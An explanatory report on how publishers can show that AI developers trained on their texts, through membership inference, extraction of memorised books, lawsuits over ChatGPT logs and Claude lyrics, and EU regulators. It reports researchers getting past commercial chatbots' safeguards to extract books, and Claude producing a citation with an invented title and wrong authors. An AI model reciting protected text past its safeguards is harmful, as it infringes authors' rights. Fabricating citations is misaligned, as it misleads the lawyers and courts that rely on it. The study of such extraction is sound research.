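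A method for auditors with inside access has the same weakness. In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) look for signs of a dataset in the associations that a classifier learns between keywords and labels. They train a reference model on the disputed dataset alone, measure how strongly it links each keyword to each label, and check how well these strengths correlate with the suspect model's. On medical abstracts they had sorted into five topics, the method's AUC was more than 60 per cent higher than the best rival's. However, sorting by topic made the datasets unusually distinct, and the models had only 14 million parameters. The method would need adapting for a chatbot, which doesn't assign labels. Gobeajă and colleagues warn that a strong match may come from a closely related dataset and does not show that the developer used every item.

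Tests on whole datasets therefore reduce the problem of weak signals, but the publisher still has to work out how a model that was not trained on its reports would have behaved. Zhang and colleagues accept a more modest use of membership inference. Researchers who try to extract training text from models often generate a huge number of passages and use membership inference to choose which ones to check by hand. They don't need to know the exact false positive rate, because a false alarm only gives them an extra passage to check. The publisher could use the tests in the same way, to choose which reports to try to recover from the model, which subscribers to question, or which of several chatbots to investigate first.

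### How many flags are wrong

An auditor who knew the false positive rate could still easily misread the result. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 works, of which the developer used 50. The test detects 20 per cent of used works and wrongly flags 1 per cent of unused ones. It would then flag about 10 used works and about 10 unused ones, so about half of the flagged works would be false positives.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
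|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Not used | 9.5 | 940.5 | 950 |
| Total | 19.5 | 980.5 | 1,000 |

About half of the flagged works were not used, even though the test's false positive rate is 1 per cent. The developer used only 5 per cent of the works, so a 1 per cent error rate among the rest produces about as many flags as the real uses do. A 1 per cent false positive rate therefore does not make a flagged work 99 per cent certain to have been used. The absence of a flag is even weaker evidence that a work was not used. Of the 980.5 works that the test did not flag, 40 were used, or 4.1 per cent, compared with 5 per cent before the test.

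In one test, Hayes and colleagues ranked a pool of about 14 million texts, half of which the model had trained on, by the strength of the signs of training use. Of the 1,000 texts with the strongest signs, 713 were training texts. If the model had trained on only one in 20 of the texts in the pool, about 12 per cent of the texts above the same cut-off would have been training texts.

The total number of flags can still give the owner good evidence that the developer used some of its works, even if the owner cannot name one with confidence. If the developer had used none of the 1,000 works, the owner should expect about 10 flags, and would see 20 or more only about once in 300 times. These figures assume a false positive rate of 1 per cent. If the true rate for this model and these works were 2 per cent, the owner should expect 20 flags even if the developer had used none of them, and nobody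 can rule out a rate that high for a commercial model.

### What the publisher may claim

Suppose that the publisher can get token probabilities, compares its published and unpublished reports as described above, and finds the gap of 0.05. It could honestly write:

> We compared the model's loss on our 20,000 published reports with its loss on 1,000 reports that our editors prepared in the same years but never released. The average loss on the published reports was 0.05 lower, about three standard errors. Training on the reports would explain this, but training on articles that quote them might too, as might some difference between the two groups that we have not found.

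The publisher should not read a gap of three standard errors as a one-in-a-thousand chance that the developer is innocent. That figure is the chance of drawing samples this different if the model treated both kinds of report alike, and a model that was not trained on the reports might still treat them differently. The gap also doesn't show whether the developer used any particular report, whether a particular hospital supplied the files, or whether the developer took the reports from a subscriber or a pirate site.

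The publisher can test one of the innocent explanations by running the same comparison on an older open model whose training ended before any of the reports appeared. If the older model shows the same gap, the published reports are easier to predict, and the publisher should withdraw its claim. If the older model shows no gap, the publisher can largely rule out a difference in the writing, but not the effect of articles that later quoted the reports. It can reduce that effect by leaving out any report that others have cited.

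A positive result that survives these checks is a good reason to write to the developer, ask it to preserve its records, and look for stronger evidence. The result would be more convincing alongside an independent fact, such as a subscriber's log showing that someone downloaded 6,000 reports in one night.

If the test finds nothing, the publisher has learned little about whether its reports were used in web-scale training. Tests of single texts performed only modestly in Hayes and colleagues' experiments, even with 128 reference models, and the reports would make up a far smaller share of a commercial training set. The developer could not fairly present the result as proof that it had not used the reports.

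The result would tell the publisher more about fine-tuning. The publisher could fine-tune 20 copies of an open model of similar size on its reports, mixed with other medical text, and run the test on each copy. If the test detected the reports in 19 of the copies but not in the chatbot, the publisher would have reason to doubt that the developer fine-tuned the chatbot on the whole collection in the ordinary way. The developer might still have used a few hundred of the reports, or rewritten the reports before training on them.

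## Recovering stored text from a model as evidence

A model that never trained on a long, unusual passage has almost no chance of producing it word for word, so extraction largely avoids the problem that makes membership scores hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues reject ordinary membership inference as proof of training but accept extraction for this reason.

### The odds of producing a passage by chance

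If models not trained on a report have an average loss of 2.10 per token on it, as in the earlier example, their expected total loss on a 50-token passage is 105, because loss is a logarithm and the losses of successive tokens add up. The chance that such a model would produce the passage exactly is then e⁻¹⁰⁵, or about one in 4 × 10⁴⁵.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the odds of getting the true continuation by luck by dividing the number of prompts an auditor tries by the number of plausible continuations. If each of the 50 tokens could plausibly have been one of only two words, there would be about 10¹⁵ continuations, and an auditor who tried 1,000 prompts would have roughly one chance in a trillion of getting the true one by luck. The estimate explains why extraction works, but an expert witness could not defend the exact figure, because the calculation treats all the continuations as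 about equally likely and nobody can count them in practice.

The auditor therefore has to choose a passage that is hard to guess, turn off web search, and keep the passage out of the prompt, because a model can repeat text from its prompt without having stored it. Researchers usually look for at least 50 tokens, or two or three sentences. As with hidden markers, the auditor should count every attempt, including failures.

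### Books recovered from open models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, the pirated collection that Meta used to train its Llama models. They picked 100 of the books at random and the rest by hand, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

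"Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models" tested each book by moving a 100-token window through it, ten characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. For each window, the researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. Anyone with the weights can calculate this in one pass, without sampling thousands of answers. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent, or one success in 1,000 attempts. To reach that level, a model must give each token a probability of about 87 per cent on average.

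Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, had memorised about 96 per cent of the first Harry Potter book by this measure. The table uses stricter thresholds to compare that book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in Kadrey v. Meta. Developers trained all three models on Books3, which contains both books.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, passages with at least a 1% chance | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
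|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% of the book | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Cooper and colleagues also ran the test where memorisation should have been impossible, a check that early studies of this kind often left out. They tested Phi 4, which its developer had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on a Books3 title by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The model reproduced text in only four small areas of the book, all famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. They then tested the Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold. In one book, the most likely of about 62,000 passages had roughly a one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶)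 chance of being reproduced.

This measured figure is more useful to the publisher than a theoretical one. Suppose the publisher could only send queries and tried each of its 20,000 reports 1,000 times. If each attempt had a one in 10 quadrillion chance of an accidental match, the chance of even one match in 20 million attempts would be about one in 500 million. But case reports follow a template, so their sentences are easier to guess than a novelist's. The publisher should measure the odds for its own prose by running reports it never released through an open model.

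Extracting short passages from a model does not show that anyone could obtain a whole book from it, so the researchers also tried to extract one. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a few words from the first line of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output, adding only chapter headings where it tended to stop. It produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They describe this as an extreme case, unlike most of the other books they tested.

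Extraction can also reveal training data that a developer has not disclosed. The researchers recovered distinctive passages from DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, and concluded that the developers had very likely trained these models on at least parts of some of the books. The passages may have come from a source other than Books3.

### Commercial models

Developers of commercial chatbots add safeguards that can stop a model from reciting protected text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes attempts to recover books from four models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Two of them continued a book's text on request, but the researchers had to get round the safeguards on the other two first. Extraction did not always succeed. The models' developers have since released newer ones, so the results do not show how today's chatbots would respond.

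A safeguard may stop a model from reproducing a book without removing anything from the weights, so a refusal is not evidence that the developer left the book out of training.

A developer will object that an owner who got round its safeguards provoked the output. This objection does little to rebut the claim that the model trained on the text, because a model won't produce 50 unpredictable tokens that were in neither its training data nor the prompt, however it is prompted. The objection matters more in deciding who is liable for the output. Cooper and colleagues argue that the case against a developer is stronger when simple prompts produce infringing text, and that a user who runs thousands of prompts to get one infringing answer should probably share the responsibility. The publisher should therefore begin with plain questions a doctor might ask, and leave harder tests to an expert with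 authorised access to the model.

### Text that nobody can recover

Models memorise only a small part of their training data. Cooper and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 70B memorised about 0.6 per cent of the passages in Books3. If that rate held for the fictional publisher's 20 million tokens, about 1,200 of its 200,000 passages of 100 tokens would be recoverable. The number would probably be much lower after web-scale training, because the Books3 average includes famous books that the model memorised almost whole, whereas the publisher's reports are behind a login. But the publisher needs only a few clear matches to show that the developer used some of its collection. A doctor who wrote a single report has a much smaller chance of proving that it was used.

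Meta trained Llama on *Sandman Slim*, yet the test recovered less than 0.4 per cent of the book, so a failed extraction is weak evidence that a book was not used in training. The result also depends on prompt length. The researchers could extract about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts. The longer prompts did not produce false matches in a book published after training. Llama 3 models also appear to have memorised more from books than Llama 2 models of similar size, and Llama 2 models more than Llama 1, so a publisher that finds nothing in one release has reason to test the next.

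Successful extraction shows that the model trained on the text, but not where the developer got it. The seven largest models in the study all memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*, famous quotations that appear on many websites. A paragraph from one of the publisher's reports could likewise have reached the developer through another site.

How much it matters where the developer got the text depends on the claim. In a copyright claim, the developer copied the publisher's wording whichever site it came from, although a short quotation in someone else's article may have been lawful. A claim against a hospital for passing on the files needs evidence of how they reached the developer. The publisher should therefore look for passages that exist only in its own edition, such as a sentence with a misprint that the journal's later reprint corrected. It should avoid passages with details that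 could identify a patient, since a successful test would make the model disclose them.

### Whether the model itself contains a copy

Extraction has also become important in court because a model that can output a text may itself be a copy of that text. A claimant who cannot prove what happened during training, or who finds that training took place abroad, could then sue over the model that people use in the claimant's own country.

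In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case that GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, had brought over song lyrics. ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics in reply to simple prompts. According to DLA Piper, the court regarded this as sufficient evidence that the model stored the works themselves, and not only information derived from them. It held that the lyrics were in the model's parameters and that technical means could make them perceptible, which is enough for a reproduction under German and EU law. EU law defines reproduction broadly, covering indirect and partial copying "by any means and in any form". The court also held that the text and data mining exception did not cover works the model had memorised. OpenAI has appealed.

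In the same month, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. Getty Images had dropped its claim about training, which had taken place outside the UK, but still argued that Stability had infringed copyright by importing the finished model. English law forbids importing an infringing copy of a work even if it was made abroad. The court held that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store or reproduce any copyright works.

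The courts differed mainly in how they decided whether a model stores a work. The Munich court inferred storage from what the model could produce. The London court asked whether the model held the works, found that it did not, and dismissed the claim. The material probably mattered too, because popular lyrics are short and appear on many websites, so a model is likely to memorise them, whereas one photograph among an enormous number is much less likely to be recoverable. The London decision may therefore give little protection to the developer of a model that can recite a whole novel, because a judge might find that such a model does store the work.

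The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in a case that GEMA brought against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), drawing on a law firm's summary, reports that the court found four kinds of infringement of six songs. Two of the four were memorising the songs in the model in Germany and offering the model to the public. The court also applied US law, rejected a fair use defence and found that Suno had infringed by training in the United States. It compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but is still a copy. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that Suno may no longer generate close imitations of the six songs without permission. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must also pay damages.

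The comparison with an MP3 is fair for text that the model returns nearly every time, but less apt for most training data. An MP3 plays the same song every time, while a model may produce a given passage once in two attempts, once in a thousand, or effectively never.

Higher courts have yet to settle the question. Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The EU's Court of Justice could take it up in Like Company's case against Google. Szpunar's opinion in that case discusses the trained model itself, but only under the questions about training, which he advised the Court not to answer.

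When Lemley and Cooper reviewed the law in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026), no US court had decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorised. US judges had rejected the broader claim that a model is an unlawful adaptation of everything in its training data. Lemley and Cooper think courts applying current law will most likely take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract that work straightforwardly, though they find this unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented the defendants in several AI copyright cases, including Meta in Kadrey and Anthropic in Bartz. Cooper and colleagues discuss a rival view, that memorised text is a copy because the weights encode it, even if there is no practical way to extract it.

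A finding that a model is a copy would affect developers who publish their weights most. If Llama 3.1 70B contains *Harry Potter*, every download distributes another copy of the novel, and Cooper and colleagues conservatively estimate a million downloads. Fair use would also be harder to argue, because courts have been more willing to excuse copies a company uses only internally than copies it gives to the public. A model whose weights are kept private could have memorised just as much, and the researchers see no good policy reason for copyright law to treat open models more harshly.

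Under a functional test, the strength of the publisher's case would depend on how many reports it could recover from the model. If the model reproduced long passages from 12 reports, a court might find that it contained copies of those 12. The other 19,988 might also have been in the training data, but the publisher would need the developer's records to prove it.

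## Inspecting training data through a lawsuit

By suing in a US court, the publisher can obtain the developer's records through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence the other requests, even if it hurts its own case. A party can demand documents, inspect data on the other side's computers and question witnesses under oath in depositions. It can also require a company to send a representative prepared to answer questions on topics the party lists.

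The publisher needs a plausible claim first. A defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a complaint that lacks one, as OpenAI successfully did with xAI's, and judges often postpone discovery until they have ruled, though they don't have to. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and sent its first discovery requests two months later, but the judge did not rule on OpenAI's motion to dismiss until April 2025. In Concord v. Anthropic, music companies accuse Anthropic of training its Claude models on their song lyrics. Five months before the court denied Anthropic's motion to dismiss, it ordered the company to hand over 5 million records of conversations (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*, 2025). A bill in Congress, the TRAIN Act, would let copyright owners subpoena training records without suing first.

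Requests must also be proportionate. A judge can refuse one if its burden or expense outweighs its likely benefit, and a developer can argue this about almost any search through trillions of tokens.

A protective order then sets who may see the evidence. The strictest label is usually "attorneys' eyes only", which on the claimant's side lets outside lawyers and approved experts see the material but not the claimant's own staff. Anthropic put that label on 9,418 conversation records, its usage statistics and two training datasets. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), the magistrate judge kept it for the datasets and the detailed query counts, and lowered the rest to "confidential". Under the stricter label, the fictional publisher's editors could not look at the developer's training data, even though they would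 recognise a reworded case immediately. The publisher's lawyers would have to hire an outside doctor and familiarise that doctor with the collection.

### Searching OpenAI's training data

The Times and several other newspapers wanted to know how much of their work OpenAI had trained on and how often ChatGPT repeated it to users. Their first requests included a list of every item in the training data. OpenAI instead offered to let them inspect the initial training data for ChatGPT's models, and told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search these data efficiently. According to the News Plaintiffs (2026), the court then ordered OpenAI to set up a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco with laptops connected to the data. Neither of the newspapers' two main law firms had an office in the city.

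OpenAI provided two virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, so that the newspapers' lawyers and experts could search its training data. According to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential* (2024), they spent more than 150 hours searching after 1 November. On 14 November OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one machine. They recovered most of the files but not the folder structure or the file names, and without those the newspapers could not tell which of their articles had gone into which models.

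The newspapers told the court they had "no reason to believe" that the erasure was intentional, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI blames a change of settings that the newspapers had requested. It says they had wrongly stored their results on a temporary drive and could have run the searches again. On either account, the training data survived, but the newspapers lost their record of where their articles were in it because the only organised copy was on a machine that OpenAI controlled.

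The newspapers then spent three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself. They say OpenAI handed over the results nine months after telling the court that it could not search efficiently. By November 2026, the publishers suing OpenAI were asserting rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*), too many to look for by hand.

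The newspapers also wanted to query the models. OpenAI offered them $15,000 worth of queries, but they said they needed $800,000 worth. OpenAI would have charged retail prices for queries beyond its cap, according to Best of AI's *OpenAI accused of trying to profit off AI model inspection in court* (2024), which summarises an Ars Technica article. A judge weighing the burden on OpenAI would need to consider the company's own cost, which is presumably lower than the retail price.

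The fictional publisher could reduce this cost by asking for token probabilities. If the developer charges $10 per million tokens, trying each of the collection's 200,000 passages of 100 tokens 1,000 times would take 20 billion tokens and cost $200,000. With token probabilities, an expert could calculate the model's chance of reproducing each passage by running the 20 million tokens through it once, which would cost $200.

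A claimant's own tests can become evidence too. The music companies gave Anthropic the 4,659 prompts and answers they relied on, and Anthropic demanded the rest, including those where Claude had produced no lyrics. The magistrate judge refused in May 2025 because the prompts a lawyer writes reveal the lawyer's thinking, which US law protects as "work product". Later that year the court allowed Anthropic to find out how often its safeguards had worked, since the companies meant to show how often the safeguards had failed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI has made a similar demand for the prompts behind an exhibit to the Times's complaint. The fictional publisher should assume that if it goes to court with 12 successful extractions, the developer will learn how many attempts they took.

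### The dispute over users' conversations

OpenAI normally purges a conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it. The newspapers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall would be especially likely to delete the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI (2025) objected that the newspapers had no evidence for their theory and that the order overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of people. In October the parties agreed to end this duty (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025).

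By then the newspapers and OpenAI were also arguing about how many stored conversations OpenAI should hand over. The newspapers asked for 120 million from a two-year period. OpenAI proposed 20 million, with users' identifying details removed, and the newspapers accepted. After removing the details, OpenAI offered only the conversations that matched keywords. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI called 99.99 per cent of the sample irrelevant, a figure that would still leave 2,000 relevant conversations.

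Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. According to National Law Review, she reasoned that even the seemingly irrelevant ones bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. She considered that removing identities, the protective order and an "attorneys' eyes only" label protected users well enough. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order in January 2026. OpenAI had argued that she should have chosen a less burdensome method, but he found that it had cited no case requiring this.

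In December, OpenAI had handed over a version of the logs with more than 19 billion redactions to protect users' privacy. Wang put the number of logs at about 15.4 million, which gives an average of more than 1,200 redactions per log. The redactions had destroyed much of the sample's value as evidence, and she called the result "unusable". The newspapers received a more readable version a week before the period for gathering evidence ended.

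The newspapers then learned that OpenAI held two other sets of conversations, of 78 million and 10 million, and in March 2026 Wang ordered it to produce both. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her finding that OpenAI's representative was "not sufficiently or properly prepared" for his deposition. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that both sets date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reciting protected text. The newspapers say that the sets contain no conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages. If so, an article that appears in an answer must have come from the model's weights or the user's prompt, which makes these logs better evidence of memorisation than the 20 million.

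### The sanctions motion

In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for its conduct in discovery. They allege that OpenAI had already done the searches it called impossible. They say it built tools to find their articles in its training data under an internal programme called Project Giraffe, and had compiled the set of 78 million conversations by June 2023. They also allege that it deleted billions of conversations after they sued. OpenAI replaced at least 1.7 million of the 20 million agreed conversations, some because it had deleted the originals and others because of what it called a processing error. The newspapers say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages.

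The plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million ChatGPT logs, to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs show "substantial and systematic" copying, to instruct the jury accordingly, and to award them costs. US rules let a judge treat facts as proved against a party that disobeys a discovery order. If a party has instead lost data, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the data were unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to keep them from its opponent.

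OpenAI answered in August that the newspapers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", as MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports. It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on the evidence it produced. OpenAI describes its conduct as routine, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026). It had argued earlier that the Giraffe analyses addressed a different but closely related question to the newspapers', and that the extra conversations were not representative.

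The court has already found fault with the redactions and the unprepared witness. The allegation that OpenAI knowingly misled the court is harder to assess because the public copy of the motion blacks out most of the testimony behind it. OpenAI's list of filings in the case, which runs to October 2026, includes no ruling on the motion, but the decisions it lists are mostly in OpenAI's favour.

Whichever side is right, the newspapers might have avoided many trips to San Francisco by getting a sworn answer at the start about what OpenAI had already searched. The fictional publisher should ask for such an answer and for the search results, though it may not get all the results. Wang refused, at least for the time being, to make OpenAI produce or list the Giraffe analyses it made after the lawsuits began, and a developer can claim that analyses done for its lawyers are privileged.

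### Why 5 million conversations

In Concord, Anthropic held hundreds of millions of conversations from the six months in dispute, and the music companies wanted to know how often users asked Claude for lyrics. Van Keulen (2025), the magistrate judge, considered a "statistically significant sample" proportionate. As Chen (2025), in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*, pointed out, this meant a representative sample large enough to estimate the rate. Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, used the standard formula for a very large population:

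n = Z²(1 − p) / (p × E²)

Here n is the number of conversations to sample, and Z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For the calculation, both sides accepted 0.006 per cent as p, the expected share of lyric requests. E is the margin of error as a proportion of p. With E at 25 per cent, n is 1,024,365.

The sample has to be this large because its precision depends on how many lyric requests it contains. A million conversations would contain about 60 such requests, and chance could easily shift that count by 15 either way, which gives the 25 per cent margin.

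| Sample | Who chose it | Lyric requests expected | Margin of error | Highest rate still plausible if a search finds none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Anthropic | 60 | 25% | 3 per million |
| 5 million | The court | 300 | 11.3% | 0.6 per million |
| 24.5 million | The music companies | 1,470 | 5% | 0.12 per million |

In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), the music companies argued that a small sample would miss rare but important events, such as Anthropic's founder using Claude to look for their lyrics. Anthropic replied that the companies had accused "countless users" of requesting lyrics and were now treating such requests as extremely rare. At the hearing, experts on both sides accepted that a margin of error between 10 and 25 per cent would be valid, and the magistrate judge chose 11.3 per cent.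 She had also lost some confidence in Chen's declaration, which supported the 25 per cent margin with a citation that gave a real article an invented title and the wrong authors. The errors arose when Anthropic's lawyers used Claude to format the citation.

A sample of 5 million conversations would contain, on average, five examples of an event that happens once in a million conversations, and would miss the event entirely less than 1 per cent of the time. It would miss an event that happens once in 10 million conversations 61 per cent of the time. If a search of the sample finds no examples, the true rate is probably below 0.6 per million, but that could still mean 300 infringing answers among 500 million conversations.

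Half the sample came from the 27 days before the lawsuit and half from the five months after it. This split helps show whether Claude's behaviour changed, but anyone estimating an overall rate has to give the second period more weight.

The same sample size would have suited the dispute over deleted ChatGPT conversations less well. In a proposed order of June 2025, OpenAI suggested drawing 5 million conversations from all users' chats and 5 million only from chats that users had kept, then comparing how many prompts in each sample mentioned a newspaper or a paywall. Suppose a tenth of all chats were deleted, and those were twice as likely as kept chats to contain such a keyword. If keywords were as rare as lyric requests, the first sample would contain about 330 matching prompts and the second 300. Chance alone often produces a gap of 30, so the test would usually have missed this difference.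 Comparing the kept chats with the deleted ones would have been more sensitive.

Inspectors can also sample training data, but this is a poor substitute for a full search. Suppose a developer trained on 10 billion documents, including all 20,000 of the fictional publisher's reports. A random sample of 5 million documents would contain about 10 of the reports, enough to prove use but not to identify the rest. If the developer had used only 500 reports, there would be a 78 per cent chance that the sample contained none of them.

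### An inspection protocol for the publisher

The publisher's lawyers could propose these terms to the developer, and ask the judge to impose them if it refuses:

> 1. The Developer shall state on oath whether anyone has searched its data for the Publisher's reports, and shall produce the results or list what it withholds as privileged.
> 2. The Developer shall give the Expert every version it holds of the Model's data: files as acquired, files after filtering, the final initial-training and fine-tuning sets, and any user submissions used in training. It shall list the versions it has deleted, with dates and reasons, and shall delete no more.
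> 3. The Expert shall search for three distinctive ten-word phrases from each report, use MinHash to find near-duplicates, and compare each candidate with the full report.
> 4. The Expert shall first test the method on a copy of the data containing 200 reports that the Publisher has altered, and improve it if it finds fewer than 180. The Expert shall also search for 1,000 reports that the Publisher never released.
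> 5. The Expert shall log every search, and the file, version and position of every match, and shall store a copy of the log each day outside the Developer's systems.
> 6. The Developer shall provide the Model's token probabilities for every report, with web search and output filters switched off.
> 7. The Developer shall pay for computing and the Publisher for the Expert, until the court decides who bears the cost.
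> 8. The Expert shall report the matches to both parties' outside lawyers, and shall reveal no other data.

The list of versions matters because finding a report in the files as the developer acquired them proves copying but not training. If the developer has deleted the final set but kept the filtering code, the expert may be able to recreate that set by running the code on the acquired files.

The test in the fourth term helps the parties judge how far to trust a search that finds nothing. MinHash, with the settings described earlier, finds about 94 per cent of reports with 40 of their 1,000 words changed, so an expert who finds only 120 of the 200 has made a mistake. The unreleased reports are a check for false matches. If the search flags 50 of them as matches, it is probably detecting the template that many case reports share.

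A developer will probably object to the burden of searching trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens take up about 40 terabytes, so a server that reads and checks one gigabyte a second would need about 11 hours to compare them all with the publisher's 60,000 phrases. The near-duplicate search takes more work, but the expert can discard non-medical documents first. The publisher should give the judge such an estimate early, since the newspapers had little with which to counter OpenAI's statement that a search would take a very long time.

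The expert should be neutral. US judges can appoint one, though they rarely do, and each side usually hires its own. A neutral expert could examine data that the developer would not show to anyone working for the publisher, and could use software that searches the data without displaying other people's records. The parties would also have one set of results to argue about. One expert's mistake would affect both sides, so each side's own specialist should be able to read the log and ask for a search to be rerun.

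### Courts without general discovery

French and German courts have no equivalent of US discovery. Each side relies mainly on the evidence it already has, though a judge may order the opponent to produce particular documents. A request for a list of every item in the training data would almost certainly fail. But both countries have special procedures for copyright owners.

In France a judge can authorise a *saisie-contrefaçon*, in which a court officer arrives unannounced, often with a technical expert, and records or seizes evidence of infringement. The rights owner must then sue within about a month. The developer has no time to delete files, which gives the owner an advantage the Times never had. However, the officer can act only in France, so a developer that keeps its data and trains its models in the United States may have little there to seize.

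German copyright law lets an owner demand inspection of documents or objects under the other side's control if infringement is sufficiently likely and the demand is proportionate. The owner therefore needs substantial evidence beforehand, such as the passages the fictional publisher extracted from the model. Under a practice that German courts developed in patent cases, an independent expert carries out the inspection. The owner's lawyers attend but must keep what they see secret, even from their client. The court then decides how much of the expert's report to release. A claimant with strong evidence from the model's outputs may not need an inspection, as in GEMA's case against OpenAI.

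An owner who sues in Europe can also seek evidence in the United States. Under a federal statute, a US court may order a person or company in its district to hand over evidence for use in a foreign case. The judge can refuse or narrow the request, and the developer would raise the same objections about burden and secrecy as in a US lawsuit.

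## Inspection by data protection and AI regulators

A regulator can demand a developer's records without suing or first persuading a judge that a claim is plausible, and its own staff can read what it obtains. However, it may use these powers only to enforce the law it is responsible for. Of the two main EU laws in this area, one protects personal data and the other regulates AI, and training on a publisher's copyrighted reports does not in itself breach either.

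### What a data protection authority may demand

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, covers any developer that collects, stores or trains on such data about people in the EU while offering them a service. An independent authority in each EU country enforces it. Under Article 58, the authority may order a company to provide any information it needs. It may also audit the company, access personal data, and enter premises to examine equipment, subject to national rules on searches. It can use these powers on a developer, a hospital that let case reports leak, or a cloud firm that stored them.

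In 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) made an unannounced inspection of a children's hospital facility in Dublin, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Whistleblowers had raised concerns, and the DPC had learned that someone had seen and disclosed a child's medical file without authorisation. The fictional publisher has no power to make unannounced inspections of the hospitals that subscribe to its reports, and even its proposed audit clause requires 30 days' notice for routine inspections.

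The GDPR also requires developers to write some of the documents that an authority will want. A company must complete a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to put people at high risk, such as large-scale use of health data. The assessment describes the processing, the risks to people and the safeguards. The maker of the medical chatbot should have written one before fine-tuning on patients' case reports, and a proper assessment would show where the reports came from. The publisher has no right to see it, but an authority can demand it, and failing to write one is a breach.

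False answers to written questions can mislead a regulator. During an Irish inquiry into data transfers, TikTok said it stored no European users' data on servers in China. In April 2025 it admitted it had stored a limited amount there. The DPC fined TikTok €530 million that month over remote access to European users' data by staff in China. It then opened a second inquiry, into the storage, and inspected the company's offices in November. TikTok has appealed against the fine. An AI developer could also give a wrong answer about its training data, even in good faith, and an authority that only read documents might not notice.

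### When a model counts as anonymous

Copying a patient's report into a training set counts as processing personal data. Whether the finished model contains personal data is less clear. If it doesn't, the GDPR does not apply to the model and gives the patient no rights over it. In September 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, how to decide. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) gives the national authorities guidance but leaves them to decide each case.

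To decide whether a model is anonymous, an authority first considers its purpose. A model can't be anonymous if it was fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice, or designed to give out personal data from its training set. Most language models have no such purpose. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepts that these may be anonymous but not that they always are, because their weights can hold personal data that someone can extract.

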